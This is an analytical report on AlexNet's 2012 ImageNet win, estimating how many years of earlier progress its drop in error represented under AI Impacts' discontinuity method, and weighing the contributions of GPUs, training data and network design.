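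Both systems did poorly on the same sorts of objects, particularly hand tools. AlexNet's accuracy was 0.31 on ladles and 0.36 on hatchets, against 0.11 and 0.13 for Tokyo. Tokyo classified only eight in 100 spatula photographs correctly. Both systems classified every geyser correctly. AlexNet's advantage was therefore broad, but it still did poorly on the categories that were hard for the other systems.

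Many of AlexNet's remaining mistakes confused closely related categories. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting avocados to zucchinis*, rescored its guesses so that, for example, any breed of dog counted as correct for a photograph of a Dalmatian. On this looser test, AlexNet told dogs from other objects with an accuracy above 0.99, and birds with 0.98. Having five guesses makes the test easier, but the figures suggest that the 120 dog breeds were hard mainly because they resemble one another.

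AlexNet's lead also did not depend on being allowed five guesses. In a supplement to the same paper, Russakovsky and colleagues compared AlexNet with Oxford's entry using one to five guesses, and AlexNet led by 10.8 to 11.7 points at every number of guesses.

### Old and new methods on the same 2010 photographs

AlexNet also has a score on the 2010 test set, which had already been used to test the 2010 winner and Xerox's later system. Krizhevsky and colleagues did most of their experiments on the 2010 version because the organisers had published its test labels.

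| System | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| NEC-UIUC, winner in 2010 (six sub-systems) | 47.1% | 28.2% |
| Xerox, published in 2011 (two classifiers) | 45.7% | 25.7% |
| AlexNet, 2012 (one network) | 37.5% | 17.0% |

Top-5 error fell by 2.5 percentage points from the first system to the second, and by 8.7 points from the second to the third. If anything, the table understates the second drop, because it compares one network with earlier ensembles. Without averaging over the ten squares, AlexNet's error was 18.3%, still more than seven points below Xerox's.

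When the labels are public, a team that checks many designs against the same test set risks choosing one that happens to suit those photographs. Xerox's researchers had the same opportunity, though, and AlexNet had a similar lead in the 2012 contest, where the labels were secret.

AlexNet's results also fit the evidence from older systems that the extra dog breeds made the 2012 contest harder. Its single-network error was 17.0% on the 2010 images and 18.2% on the 2012 validation images. This 1.2-point rise was much smaller than the 5.4-point rise between two similar Xerox systems, perhaps because learned filters were better at distinguishing similar breeds.

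### The 18.9% in the conference's abstract

On the conference's web page, Krizhevsky and colleagues report a top-1 error of 39.7% and a top-5 error of 18.9% on the 2010 test set, but the abstract printed in the paper itself gives 37.5% and 17.0%.

The web abstract appears to be an earlier version that nobody updated. It doesn't mention the 2012 contest, and it refers to dropout only as "a new regularization method". It also lists 500,000 neurons, while the final paper lists 650,000, so the 18.9% probably comes from a smaller network. Two other differences are weaker evidence. The web version lists 1.3 million training images instead of 1.2 million, but the exact number was 1,261,406, which could be rounded either way. It also describes "two globally connected layers" plus a softmax, while the paper describes three fully connected layers, but this may only be a different way of counting the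 last layer.

The same group reported a third result in its July 2012 dropout paper, a top-1 error of 42.4% on the 2010 test set. Hinton and colleagues trained this network for about four days on a single GTX 580 graphics card. Its layout was more complicated than the final AlexNet's, with groups of filters connected to random selections of filters in the layer below, and a second, smaller copy of the photograph fed into layer 2. By October the team had dropped both features and moved to two cards.

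The three top-1 errors, 42.4%, 39.7% and 37.5%, may not show steady improvement over 2012. The 37.5% result came last, but the 39.7% network is undated and could be older than the July paper.

The history of the code makes this variety of scores less surprising. Hsu writes that Krizhevsky started from cuda-convnet, a program he had already written to train convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures. He extended it to use more than one GPU, then spent about a year adjusting the network's settings and retraining it on ImageNet. So many versions existed that the Computer History Museum needed help from a team at Google, which had bought the three researchers' company, to identify which one to publish. The museum released the original 2012 source code in March 2025.

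## How many years of earlier progress was the drop worth?

At the rate of progress between the 2010 and 2011 contests, the drop to AlexNet's 16.4% would have taken about three to six extra years, depending on how one measures error. AI Impacts (2020) calculated this range in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* and concluded that AlexNet fell short of the ten-year jump the group looks for. Other inputs, some more reasonable than others, give answers from almost nothing to about 17 years, because the earlier trend consists only of the change from 2010 to 2011.

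### The AI Impacts calculation

The method measures how many years early an advance arrived. AI Impacts takes the average yearly progress up to the previous record, works out how many years the new advance would have taken at that rate, and subtracts the years that actually passed. In its example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the development is a discontinuity of 95 years.

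The subtraction means that catching up after a delay doesn't count. If a field stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, the result is zero years. AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" if it is worth at least ten years and "large" if it is worth at least a hundred.

For ImageNet, let $e$ be the winning error in a given year and $f$ the scale on which one measures it. The contests were a year apart, so

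$$\text{years} = \frac{f(e_{2012}) - f(e_{2011})}{f(e_{2011}) - f(e_{2010})} - 1$$

On the plain scale, $f(e) = e$, the winning error fell by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011 (28.2% to 25.8%) and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. Dividing 9.4 by 2.4 gives 3.9, so the 2012 drop was worth 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate. It took one year, so the jump was 2.9 years, which AI Impacts rounds to 3. AI Impacts also reports a jump of 4 years using the logarithm of the error and 6 years using the reciprocal, $1/e$. All three figures use AlexNet's provided-data entry.

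### Why the scale matters

Steady progress means something different on each scale. On the plain scale, the error falls by the same number of percentage points every year. On the log scale, it falls by the same proportion every year. On the reciprocal scale, the average number of images per mistake, which is one divided by the error rate, rises by the same amount every year. The 2010 winner made one mistake for every 3.5 images, the 2011 winner one for every 3.9, and AlexNet one for every 6.1.

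AI Impacts considers the log and reciprocal scales more plausible, because it expects that going from 50% wrong to 49% is easier than going from 2% to 1%. Both steps remove one percentage point, but the second removes half of the remaining mistakes, which are probably the hardest ones. The trend on the plain scale also couldn't have lasted, because at 2.4 points a year the winning error would have reached zero by 2022.

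AI Impacts published only the rounded number of years for each scale. The figures below are new calculations from the contest scores, and they match its results.

| Scale | Change, 2010 to 2011 | Change, 2011 to 2012 | Years of earlier progress | Error expected in 2012 | Contest nearest to when the trend reaches 16.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 2.9 | 23.4% | 2015 |
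| Natural log of error | 0.089 | 0.453 | 4.1 | 23.6% | 2016 |
| Reciprocal of error | 0.33 images per mistake | 2.22 images per mistake | 5.7 | 23.8% | 2018 (after the last contest) |

AI Impacts used logarithms to base 2, but the base makes no difference, since dividing one change by the other cancels it.

Extending the earlier trend to 2012 gives an expected winning error of about 23.5% on all three scales, and AlexNet beat that by seven points or a little more. The scales differ in how long the earlier trend would have taken to reach AlexNet's error. On the log and reciprocal scales, each further percentage point takes longer than the last, so the same drop equals more years of earlier progress.

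The log scale is also the easiest to put in everyday terms, because it measures proportional change. The winning error fell by 8.5% of its previous value in 2011 and by 36% in 2012. In the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their network "almost halved the error rate", which somewhat overstates the cut. Even the 15.3% error of the entry that used outside data was only 42% below the runner-up's 26.2%.

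AI Impacts generally leans towards an exponential trend when the shape is unclear. For falling error, that means using a log scale, on which the drop was worth about four years of earlier progress. The contest scores can't show which scale is right, because a straight line fits the two earlier scores on any scale.

The error needed for a ten-year jump also depends on the scale. On the log scale, the 2012 winner would have needed an error of 9.7%, which no provided-data entry achieved until 2014. On the reciprocal scale, it would have needed 13.3%, which the best teams beat in 2013. On the plain scale, a ten-year jump was impossible, because even a perfect score in 2012 would have been a jump of only 9.75 years. The better of the two people who took the test had an error of 5.1%, which would have been a jump of 7.6 years. AlexNet was therefore certain to fall short of ten years on the plain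 scale, so only the results on the other two scales are evidence about the size of its jump.

### Changing the inputs

The table below applies the same formula to other scores. All the rows are new calculations, and only the first corresponds to figures that AI Impacts published.

| Scores used | Error | Log | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winners, provided data (28.2%, 25.8%, 16.4%) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
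| AlexNet's outside-data entry (15.3%) | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| One AlexNet network, validation images (18.2%) | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| All systems on the 2010 test images (28.2%, 25.7%, 17.0%) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Earlier rate from Xerox alone (33.6% to 25.8%) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 2011 winner one point better (24.8%) | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 2011 winner one point worse (26.8%) | 6.4 | 8.6 | 11.8 |
| Older approach's average rate, 2010 to 2012 (28.2% to 26.2%) | 9.8 | 12.7 | 16.9 |

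The estimate depends fairly little on which AlexNet score is used. The famous 15.3% adds between half a year and a year and a half. The score of a single network, without the averaging that also helped the earlier winners, still gives about two to four years of earlier progress.

The results on the 2010 images are the best check on the effect of the changes in categories, because all three systems classified the same photographs. By these results, the drop was worth 2.5 to 4.8 years of earlier progress, slightly less than the contest scores give. They may understate the drop, since AlexNet's 17.0% comes from a single network. The second and third scores also come from published papers, and the gaps between them are not exactly a year.

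The estimate depends far more on the earlier rate of progress than on AlexNet's score. That rate comes from a fall of only 2.4 points, and because the formula divides by this fall, a small change in it has a large effect. If NEC-UIUC, the 2010 winner, had returned in 2011 and beaten Xerox by one point, the jump on the plain scale would have been 1.5 years instead of 2.9. If Xerox's entry had been one point worse, the jump would have been 6.4 years on the plain scale and would have passed the ten-year threshold on the reciprocal scale.

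Most of this uncertainty comes from which teams entered. The random selection of test photographs adds little, because with 150,000 test images in 2010 and 100,000 in 2011, it gives the 2.4-point fall a standard error of only about 0.2 points.

Xerox's results alone suggest a much faster trend. Its error fell by 7.8 points from 2010 to 2011, and another fall of that size would have brought it to 18.0% in 2012, putting AlexNet's 16.4% only 0.2 years ahead. This is the strongest calculation against a jump, but a team behind the leaders can improve quickly by adopting methods that already work elsewhere. Tokyo's error fell by 9.8 points from 2011 to 2012, more than the winning error did, yet Tokyo still didn't beat Xerox's 2011 score. Xerox's progress had also slowed by 2012, so its best year is a poor guide to how fast the record would have kept falling.

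The opposite problem appears if the earlier rate comes from the older approach's most recent year. Its best error rose from 25.8% in 2011 to 26.2% in 2012, so there is no progress to extrapolate, and the formula gives no meaningful answer. Averaging over both years gives a rate of one point a year. At that rate the older approach would have needed another 9.8 years to get from 26.2% to 16.4%, or 12.7 and 16.9 years on the other scales. (Both results date from the same contest, so there is no elapsed year to subtract.)

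These last figures exceed the ten-year threshold on two of the three scales, but they are too high because the 2012 images were harder, which made the older approach's progress look smaller than it was. AI Impacts also tracks the best result so far, so the runner-up's 26.2% would not replace the previous year's 25.8%.

AI Impacts acknowledges this weakness. It calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous" and treats it as a straight line for simplicity. Even a jump of more than ten years would have been hard to call "robust" with so little data.

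More recent work shows how much this kind of judgment depends on scatter in the data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses scores on many benchmarks to place AI systems on a common scale of capability, partly to detect when progress speeds up. The paper tests this method on artificial data in which the start of the acceleration is known. Raising the noise from half its standard level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The paper also warns that several benchmarks reaching their maximum scores in quick succession can be misleading, because nobody knows how difficult one benchmark is relative to another. The noise in ImageNet results can't be estimated from the first two contests.

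### Where the older approach would have gone

The older approach's results after 2012 give a longer trend. Its best error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 22.4% in 2013, when the National University of Singapore entered a system of this kind, according to ImageNet's 2013 results. At that rate, about 1.9 points a year, the older approach would have reached AlexNet's 16.4% in about 2016. If the error had instead fallen by a constant proportion, about 7.4% a year, it would have reached 16.4% in about 2017. By this measure, AlexNet was four to five years early, which is within the three-to-six-year range from the two earlier contests alone.

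The two contests in between show how much results varied around the trend. This calculation is also new. The older approach's best errors from 2010 to 2013 were 28.2%, 25.8%, 26.2% and 22.4%. The best-fitting straight line falls by 1.7 points a year and passes through 24.8% in 2012. None of the four results is more than 1.4 points from the line, while AlexNet is 8.4 points below it, equal to 4.9 years of progress at that rate. Four results are few for estimating a trend, but ordinary variation between contests looks much too small to account for AlexNet's score.

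The 2010 test images provide a second check, which the changes in categories can't affect. *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification*, by Oxford's Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, reports a top-5 error of 20.8% on these images for their Deep Fisher Network. Without the network's extra layer of Fisher vector encoding, the error was 23.65%. That was already two points lower than Xerox's published result of 2011, and Oxford's SIFT vectors were less than a sixth as long as Xerox's.

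The table compares three versions of this extrapolation, all calculated for this report. Each starts from the 28.2% error rate of 2010 and gives the number of years after 2012 that the older approach would have needed to match AlexNet.

| Older approach's result in 2013 | AlexNet score to match | Error | Log | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 22.4%, contest images of each year | 16.4% | 4.1 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
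| Deep Fisher Network, 20.8%, 2010 images | 17.0% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Oxford without the added layer, 23.65%, 2010 images | 17.0% | 5.4 | 6.6 | 8.3 |

The gap between the last two rows comes entirely from one added layer, and it is unclear whether a forecast of progress without AlexNet should include that layer. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to find how far the analogy between convolutional networks and hand-designed systems goes, and they cite AlexNet's success as part of the reason, which suggests leaving the layer out. But they also cite attempts to feed one encoding into another going back to 2006, so somebody might well have tried it with Fisher vectors anyway. Training needed no graphics cards and took about a day on the SIFT descriptors, using a cluster with 200 processor cores.

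The harder categories affect the first row. The Deep Fisher Network's error was 20.8% on the 2010 images but 23.1% in the 2013 contest, which used the same images as 2012. If the two versions of the system were equally good, the newer images were about 2.3 points harder for this type of classifier. In that case, the contest scores understate the older approach's progress and make AlexNet look further ahead of the trend than it was.

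The extrapolation also assumes that the older approach would have kept improving steadily for another three to seven years, which nobody can check. Most teams had moved to convolutional networks by 2013, so the older approach probably received less work than it otherwise would have. If everyone had kept working on it, its error might have fallen faster, or it might have levelled off.

Tokyo's results are a useful comparison because the team changed its method so little. Its error on the same test images fell by 1.7 points from 2012 to 2013. At that pace, it would have matched AlexNet about 5.6 years after the 2012 contest. A forecaster in 2012 couldn't have used any of these checks, since they all rely on 2013 results. But they are better evidence of how far ahead AlexNet was than the two earlier contests are, and most of them imply a lead of three to seven years.

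### Does a jump of this size count as a discontinuity?

AlexNet's drop in error doesn't count as a break in the trend under AI Impacts' threshold, and it was small compared with many of the jumps the group found in other trends. Of the 38 trends AI Impacts collected, 20 contain a jump of at least ten years' progress and 15 contain one of at least a hundred. It estimates that nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive. The group chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these shares are a poor guide to technology in general.

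*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews earlier studies and finds that performance on particular tasks sometimes jumps, but very large jumps appear to be rare and general capabilities tend to improve more smoothly. This applies particularly when researchers compare systems across small increases in computing power. The 2011 and 2012 ImageNet winners were quite different systems, a year apart, so the finding is only loosely relevant to AlexNet.

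The case for calling the drop a discontinuity is that AI Impacts' general definition sets no minimum number of years. As an example of a discontinuity, AI Impacts gives a 2007 jump in computer chess worth a little over five years. AlexNet's jump was about the same size, at 4.1 years on the log scale and 5.7 on the reciprocal scale. AI Impacts uses a ten-year threshold to decide which jumps to report, and it listed AlexNet's six-year figure separately, among notable jumps of less than ten years.

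Counting in years also makes jumps look smaller in fields that were already improving quickly. If the winning error had fallen by only 0.24 points from 2010 to 2011, the same 9.4-point drop would have been worth 38 years. The figure for nuclear weapons is enormous largely because explosives had improved so slowly before them. A ten-year threshold suits measures that people have followed for centuries, such as the height of buildings, better than a contest that lasted eight years.

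A defender of the threshold could argue that years are the right unit for planning, because people preparing for a new technology need to know how early it might arrive. A technology that arrives four years early leaves them more time to adjust than one that arrives forty years early, however fast the field was moving. This is a fair reason to treat AlexNet as less alarming than a hundred-year jump, but it doesn't make the result any less of a departure from the trend.

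The drop also beat the previous record by an unusually large margin. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that ImageNet's record curve looks smooth partly because researchers stop tuning once they have narrowly beaten the best earlier result. His example is batch normalisation, a later technique for training deep networks. He writes that removing it would badly hurt modern systems, yet the paper that introduced it lowered the best top-5 error only from 4.94% to 4.82%. If he is right, a large advance in method can produce only a small improvement in the record. Entrants in the 2012 contest had less reason to stop early, because they couldn't see their rivals' scores before the deadline. AlexNet's result may therefore reflect more of its method's advantage than record-setting results usually do.

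Comparing AlexNet with the other 2012 entries also suggests a break, and this comparison doesn't depend on estimating a trend. The next four teams finished within 3.4 points of one another, and AlexNet was 9.8 points ahead of the best of them. That gap is hard to describe as ordinary progress. The evidence supports a real jump worth roughly three to six years of earlier progress, though the exact number is uncertain. Whether the jump counts as a "discontinuity" depends mostly on whether the term requires ten years of progress.

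## What did GPUs, data and network design each contribute?

AlexNet's main ingredients all existed before 2012. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network with backpropagation in 1989. Researchers were running neural networks on graphics cards by the mid-2000s, and the contest's first photographs came out in 2010. The rival teams had the same photographs as the Toronto team and could have bought the same cards for about $500 each.

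By January 2011, one group already had most of what AlexNet would use. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) trained convolutional networks on several graphics cards, including two GTX 580s, the type of card AlexNet later used. They set records on three benchmarks of small pictures and concluded that such networks were the best image recognisers available, "provided there is a labeled dataset of sufficient size". Their datasets had tens of thousands of pictures each, while the ImageNet contest had 1.2 million.

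GPUs made it practical to train a large network dozens of times. The contest provided barely enough photographs to train it, and newer training methods, especially dropout, improved it from roughly matching the older approach to beating it by a wide margin. Each of these depended on the others, so the drop in error can't be divided neatly among the three.

### How much faster were graphics cards?

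Published GPU speed-ups range from about 3 times to more than 70 times, largely because researchers compared their GPUs with very different CPU programs. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) reported one of the earliest speed-ups for convolutional networks. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) covered networks that learn from unlabelled data.

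| Work | Type of network | Compared with | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chellapilla and colleagues | Convolutional, for reading characters | Ordinary convolution code on a processor | 3.1 to 4.1 times |
| Raina and colleagues | Fully connected | Two-core processor with a highly optimised library | 13 to 73 times |
| Raina and colleagues | Each neuron connected to one patch of the picture | The same | 9 to 10 times |
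| Cireşan and colleagues | Convolutional | Desktop processor with compiler-optimised code | 10 to 60 times |

The size of the 2006 GPU speed-up depends heavily on the CPU code used as the baseline. Chellapilla and colleagues also made their CPU code 2.4 to 3.0 times faster by rewriting convolution as matrix multiplication and using an optimised library. If both speed-ups were measured from the same baseline, the GPU was only about a third faster than the optimised CPU code.

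Graphics cards had improved a great deal by 2009, but how much they sped up the work still depended on the network. A card works best when multiplying large matrices, which keep all its cores busy. Raina and colleagues got their largest speed-up with a fully connected network of 45 million weights. The card processed a million examples in about 29 minutes, while a two-core processor took almost 35 hours. When each neuron took input from only one patch of the image, the matrices were smaller and the card was about ten times faster than the processor.

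Network size had a similar effect in the work of Cireşan and colleagues. Small networks fitted in the CPU's fast cache memory and left the GPU partly idle, so the GPU was only a little over ten times faster. For their largest networks, one pass through the training data took 35 minutes on the GPU and more than 35 hours on the CPU.

Three years before AlexNet, some researchers were already aiming at the kind of photographs that ImageNet contains. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, reported a speed-up of about a hundred times and argued that it made convolutional networks usable on high-resolution natural images.

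### How long would AlexNet have taken without them?

Training one AlexNet on a good desktop processor of 2012 would probably have taken about five months, instead of five to six days on two graphics cards. The estimate starts with the number of arithmetic operations. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* counts 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps each time one photograph goes through the network. Each step is two operations, and training takes about three times as much work as making a prediction, because backpropagation also has to work out how to change the weights. With 1.2 million photographs and 90 passes, the total is

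$$0.75 \times 10^9 \times 2 \times 3 \times 1.2 \times 10^6 \times 90 \approx 4.9 \times 10^{17}.$$

OpenAI gives the result as 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup>, presumably because it rounded the inputs for publication. It also estimated the total from the hardware. Two GTX 580 cards, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations per second, would perform about 5.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations in 5.5 days at an assumed 33% of that speed. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) gives 1.42 billion operations per prediction, which implies 4.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> for all of training. The three figures agree closely, though OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three.

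A four-core desktop processor of 2012, running at 3.4 GHz, could perform at most about 220 billion operations per second. OpenAI usually assumes that programs achieve 17% of a processor's maximum, or about 37 billion operations per second here. At that speed, 4.9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations would take about 153 days.

The measured speed-ups give a wide range around this figure. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for 5.5 days, or 11 GPU-days. If a GPU was 10 to 60 times as fast as a CPU, one CPU would have needed 110 to 660 days.

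A later benchmark suggests a shorter time. *Motorcycle Classification in Urban Scenarios using Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction* (2018) cites a test in which a Tesla K40 trained a standard ImageNet network more than ten times as fast as an Intel Ivy Bridge processor. OpenAI's figures put the K40's rated speed at 2.7 times that of a GTX 580, so a GTX 580 might have been only about four times as fast as the processor. Training AlexNet on the processor would then have taken about six weeks, though with software that didn't exist in 2012.

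One CPU could have trained a single network in five months, but the Toronto team needed many networks, since Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the settings and retraining. In a year, two GPUs could train about 66 networks, and one CPU could train two. Each test of a component also required retraining the network without it, and the winning entry alone contained seven networks. With only two attempts a year, the team would have had little chance of finding good settings.

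Rival teams also had substantial computing power. Xerox's 2011 system used 16 processor cores for about a week in total, or about 112 core-days. Training AlexNet on four cores would have taken 153 days, or about 600 core-days. The 200-core cluster Oxford used for its Deep Fisher Network could have done this work in three days if it had divided perfectly among the cores.

Training a neural network was hard to divide among machines. Raina and colleagues explain that each change to the weights depends on the changes before it, so a team can't simply give each machine a share of the photographs and add up the results at the end. The Fisher vector method was easier to divide, because a cluster can compute each photograph's vector, and train each category's classifier, independently.

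By 2012, Google had trained a large network without GPUs. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes a network with a billion connections, trained for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 cores in total. That is 48,000 core-days, about 80 times the estimate for AlexNet. Mainly companies with data centres could train on that scale, whereas GPUs let two graduate students and their supervisor run this kind of experiment.

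### Was AlexNet's training unusually large for its time?

AlexNet used far more computation than the earlier trend would suggest. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collects estimates of the computation used to train 123 notable systems. This doubled about every 21 months before 2010, roughly in line with the improvement in computer chips, and about every six months afterwards.

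Their trend line for 1952 to 2011 ends at about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations, and AlexNet used about 160 times as many. At the line's doubling time of 19.6 months, a 160-fold increase takes 12 years. Subtracting the year between 2011 and 2012 puts AlexNet about 11 years ahead of the trend. This is a new calculation, based on the same idea as the earlier estimates for error. AlexNet appears to have been a bigger jump in computation than in accuracy.

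However, the comparison exaggerates the jump, because the line runs through the middle of widely scattered systems, some of them well above it. AI Impacts instead measures advances from the previous record. Sevilla and colleagues saw no noticeable discontinuity between the slower and faster trends, and their results were almost the same whether they started the faster one in 2010 or 2012. OpenAI, using fewer systems, placed the change in 2012 and estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months after it.

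The Toronto team also achieved its result without spending heavily. OpenAI notes that few machine learning researchers used GPUs before 2012. Much of the apparent jump therefore came from switching to hardware that was already cheap and on sale, which a group could do in a single step.

### What did the component tests measure?

Krizhevsky and colleagues tested several parts of AlexNet by comparing networks with and without them. The table shows how much each part reduced the error, in percentage points. The figures in the two averaging rows are differences between scores reported in the paper.

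| Component | Fall in top-1 error | Fall in top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Using two cards, with more filters in the first four layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Local response normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Keeping a middle convolutional layer | about 2 | – |
| Random colour shifts during training | more than 1 | – |
| Averaging ten squares from each test photograph | 1.5 | 1.3 |
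| Averaging five networks | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The two-card test probably understates the benefit of a larger network. The smaller network had half as many filters in its first four layers, but its last convolutional layer and fully connected layers were full size. Those layers hold nearly all the weights, so the two networks had about the same number of weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the smaller network.

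None of the measured components comes close to accounting for AlexNet's lead. On the 2010 test images, a single AlexNet beat Xerox's system by 8.7 points of top-5 error. Removing the extra filters, normalisation, overlapping pooling and the averaging of predictions over ten square patches would raise AlexNet's error by 4.0 points if their effects were additive, leaving it 4.7 points ahead. The effects may not be additive, but the remaining gap is large enough to suggest that these refinements weren't the main reason for the win.

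Depth improved AlexNet's accuracy out of proportion to the number of weights it added. Each middle convolutional layer holds only about 1% of the network's weights, yet removing one raised top-1 error by about two points. Removing a layer also reduces computation, so this test doesn't separate the effect of depth from the effect of computation.

The team considered the rectified linear unit its most important design choice, ahead of the second GPU, normalisation and overlapping pooling. The paper reports the unit's effect on training speed but not on the network's error. On CIFAR-10, a small network with rectified units reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the same network with tanh units. The speedup varied with the network's design, but rectified units were consistently several times faster.

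Like the graphics cards, this change made training faster. If the sixfold speedup applied to AlexNet, training with tanh would have taken about 33 days on the two cards instead of 5.5. The team wrote that it could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units.

The AlexNet paper gives no error figure for dropout either, but Hinton and colleagues had tested it on ImageNet in their July 2012 paper. On the 2010 test images, dropout cut their earlier network's top-1 error from 48.6% to 42.4%, taking it from worse than Xerox's 45.7% to better. That 6.2-point drop is larger than any in the table, though the final AlexNet had a different layout and might have gained more or less from dropout.

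### How much did the photographs matter?

The contest's training set was only just large enough for a network of AlexNet's size. Krizhevsky and colleagues explain this with a rough estimate of how much information the labels contain. Choosing one category out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. The labels of 1.2 million photographs therefore supply about 12 million bits to determine 60 million weights. The network could fit those labels in many ways, most of which would work badly on new photographs.

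The team found that AlexNet overfitted substantially without either dropout or the random cropping and flipping, and wrote that they would have had to use much smaller networks without the cropping. CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training pictures in 10 categories, supplies only about 166,000 bits by the same count, roughly one-seventieth of what the contest's data supplies, so a network as large as AlexNet would have been far harder to train well on it.

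Cireşan and colleagues measured how much varied training pictures help on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset. They trained networks with and without randomly shifting the pictures by up to 5%, then made the networks wider.

| Filters per layer | Training pictures | Test error | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Original | 28.9% | 93 |
| 100 | Shifted | 20.3% | 111 |
| 200 | Shifted | 19.9% | 248 |
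| 300 | Shifted | 19.5% | 532 |
| 400 | Shifted | 19.5% | 875 |

Shifting the pictures cut the error by 8.6 points and took little extra time. Making the network four times as wide took about eight times as long and cut the error by only 0.7 points, with no gain from the last increase in width. With a dataset this small, more computing power had almost stopped helping. Shifted copies are a poor substitute for new photographs, but the large gain from them shows that the networks had been trained on far too little variety.

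In another of their experiments, adding a fixed, hand-designed filter that picks out contrast reduced the error from 4.7% to 2.5% on NORB, a set of photographs with only five example objects per category. On CIFAR-10, which had 5,000 pictures per category, a similar filter raised the error from 20.3% to 21.4%. Adding hand-designed features to learned ones seems to have helped when the training pictures had little variety and increased the error when they had more.

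The 2012 paper does not include the most direct test of ImageNet's contribution, which would be to train AlexNet on fewer photographs or categories and keep everything else the same. It does include two results with more data than the contest supplied.

A single network pretrained on more than twelve times as many photographs had a top-5 error 1.6 points lower than one without pretraining, but its extra convolutional layer may explain part of the difference. The winning entry's 1.1-point gain from outside data is just as hard to interpret, because that entry also averaged two more networks.

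These small gains show how much extra, less relevant data helped a network that already had a lot. Most of the extra photographs showed things outside the contest's 1,000 categories, so the network could learn general features from them but not much about telling one contest category from another. The gains don't show that the amount of data hardly mattered. If the same rate applied in the other direction, training on a twelfth of the contest's photographs would have raised the error by only about 1.6 points, which is hard to believe of a network that already overfitted on all 1.2 million.

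The other result comes from a much larger version of the task, with 10,184 categories and 8.9 million photographs, half of them for training. AlexNet, again with an extra layer, had a top-5 error of 40.9%, and the best published result was 60.9%. This 20-point lead is much larger than the one on the 2010 contest images but about the same in proportion. AlexNet's error was 33% lower than the best published result on this task and 34% lower on the contest images. The system it was compared with here came from research on classifiers that can add new categories with little computation, so it may not have been the strongest possible comparison.

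### Why the credit doesn't divide into shares

Suppose that AlexNet needed GPUs, data and its network design, and that without any one of them the best available system would have been Xerox's. Removing any one of the three would then raise the error on the 2010 images by 8.7 points. The three increases add up to 26.1 points, three times the improvement they are supposed to explain.

Adding the ingredients one at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the first two would achieve nothing without the third, and whichever came last would get all the credit. The Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory, averages each ingredient's credit over every possible order, which comes to 2.9 points apiece. But it would split the credit equally among any three necessary ingredients, however hard each was to supply.

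GPUs, data and network design each varied by degree, and how much one helped depended on the others. Dropout lengthened training, so it was more attractive to a team with fast hardware. It also reduced overfitting, which let the team use a larger network that needed more memory and time. Wider layers helped little on CIFAR-10 but reduced top-1 error on ImageNet by 1.7 points.

One factor could also partly replace another. Google's cluster used no GPUs, and better network design can make up for a lack of computing power. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation. At that efficiency, training would take three or four days on a 2012 desktop processor instead of five months, assuming the newer design used the processor equally well. GPUs were close to essential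 for the designs of 2012 but would have been much less necessary for later ones.

The component tests avoid some of these problems because they measure only how much worse the finished network gets after one change. The results are useful for deciding whether to keep overlapping pooling, but they can't be added up to explain the whole lead over the Fisher vector method.

### Data, hardware or training methods?

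In the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues call the ImageNet dataset, supplied by Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators, the "essential missing ingredient". Earlier work gives this some support, since Cireşan and colleagues already had fast GPUs and deep convolutional networks, and named a large labelled dataset as the condition for success. But the contest's photographs had been available for more than two years when AlexNet won, and every other team in the 2012 contest had them. So although the data explains why a network could do so well on ImageNet, it can't explain why AlexNet did better than its rivals.

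According to the same reprint's new prologue, deep networks had needed both "far more labeled data and hugely more computation" since the 1980s. *Fast Convolutional Nets With fbfft* (2014), a paper on faster GPU programs, focuses on computation, which it describes as a limiting factor "until recently" for convolutional networks on large datasets.

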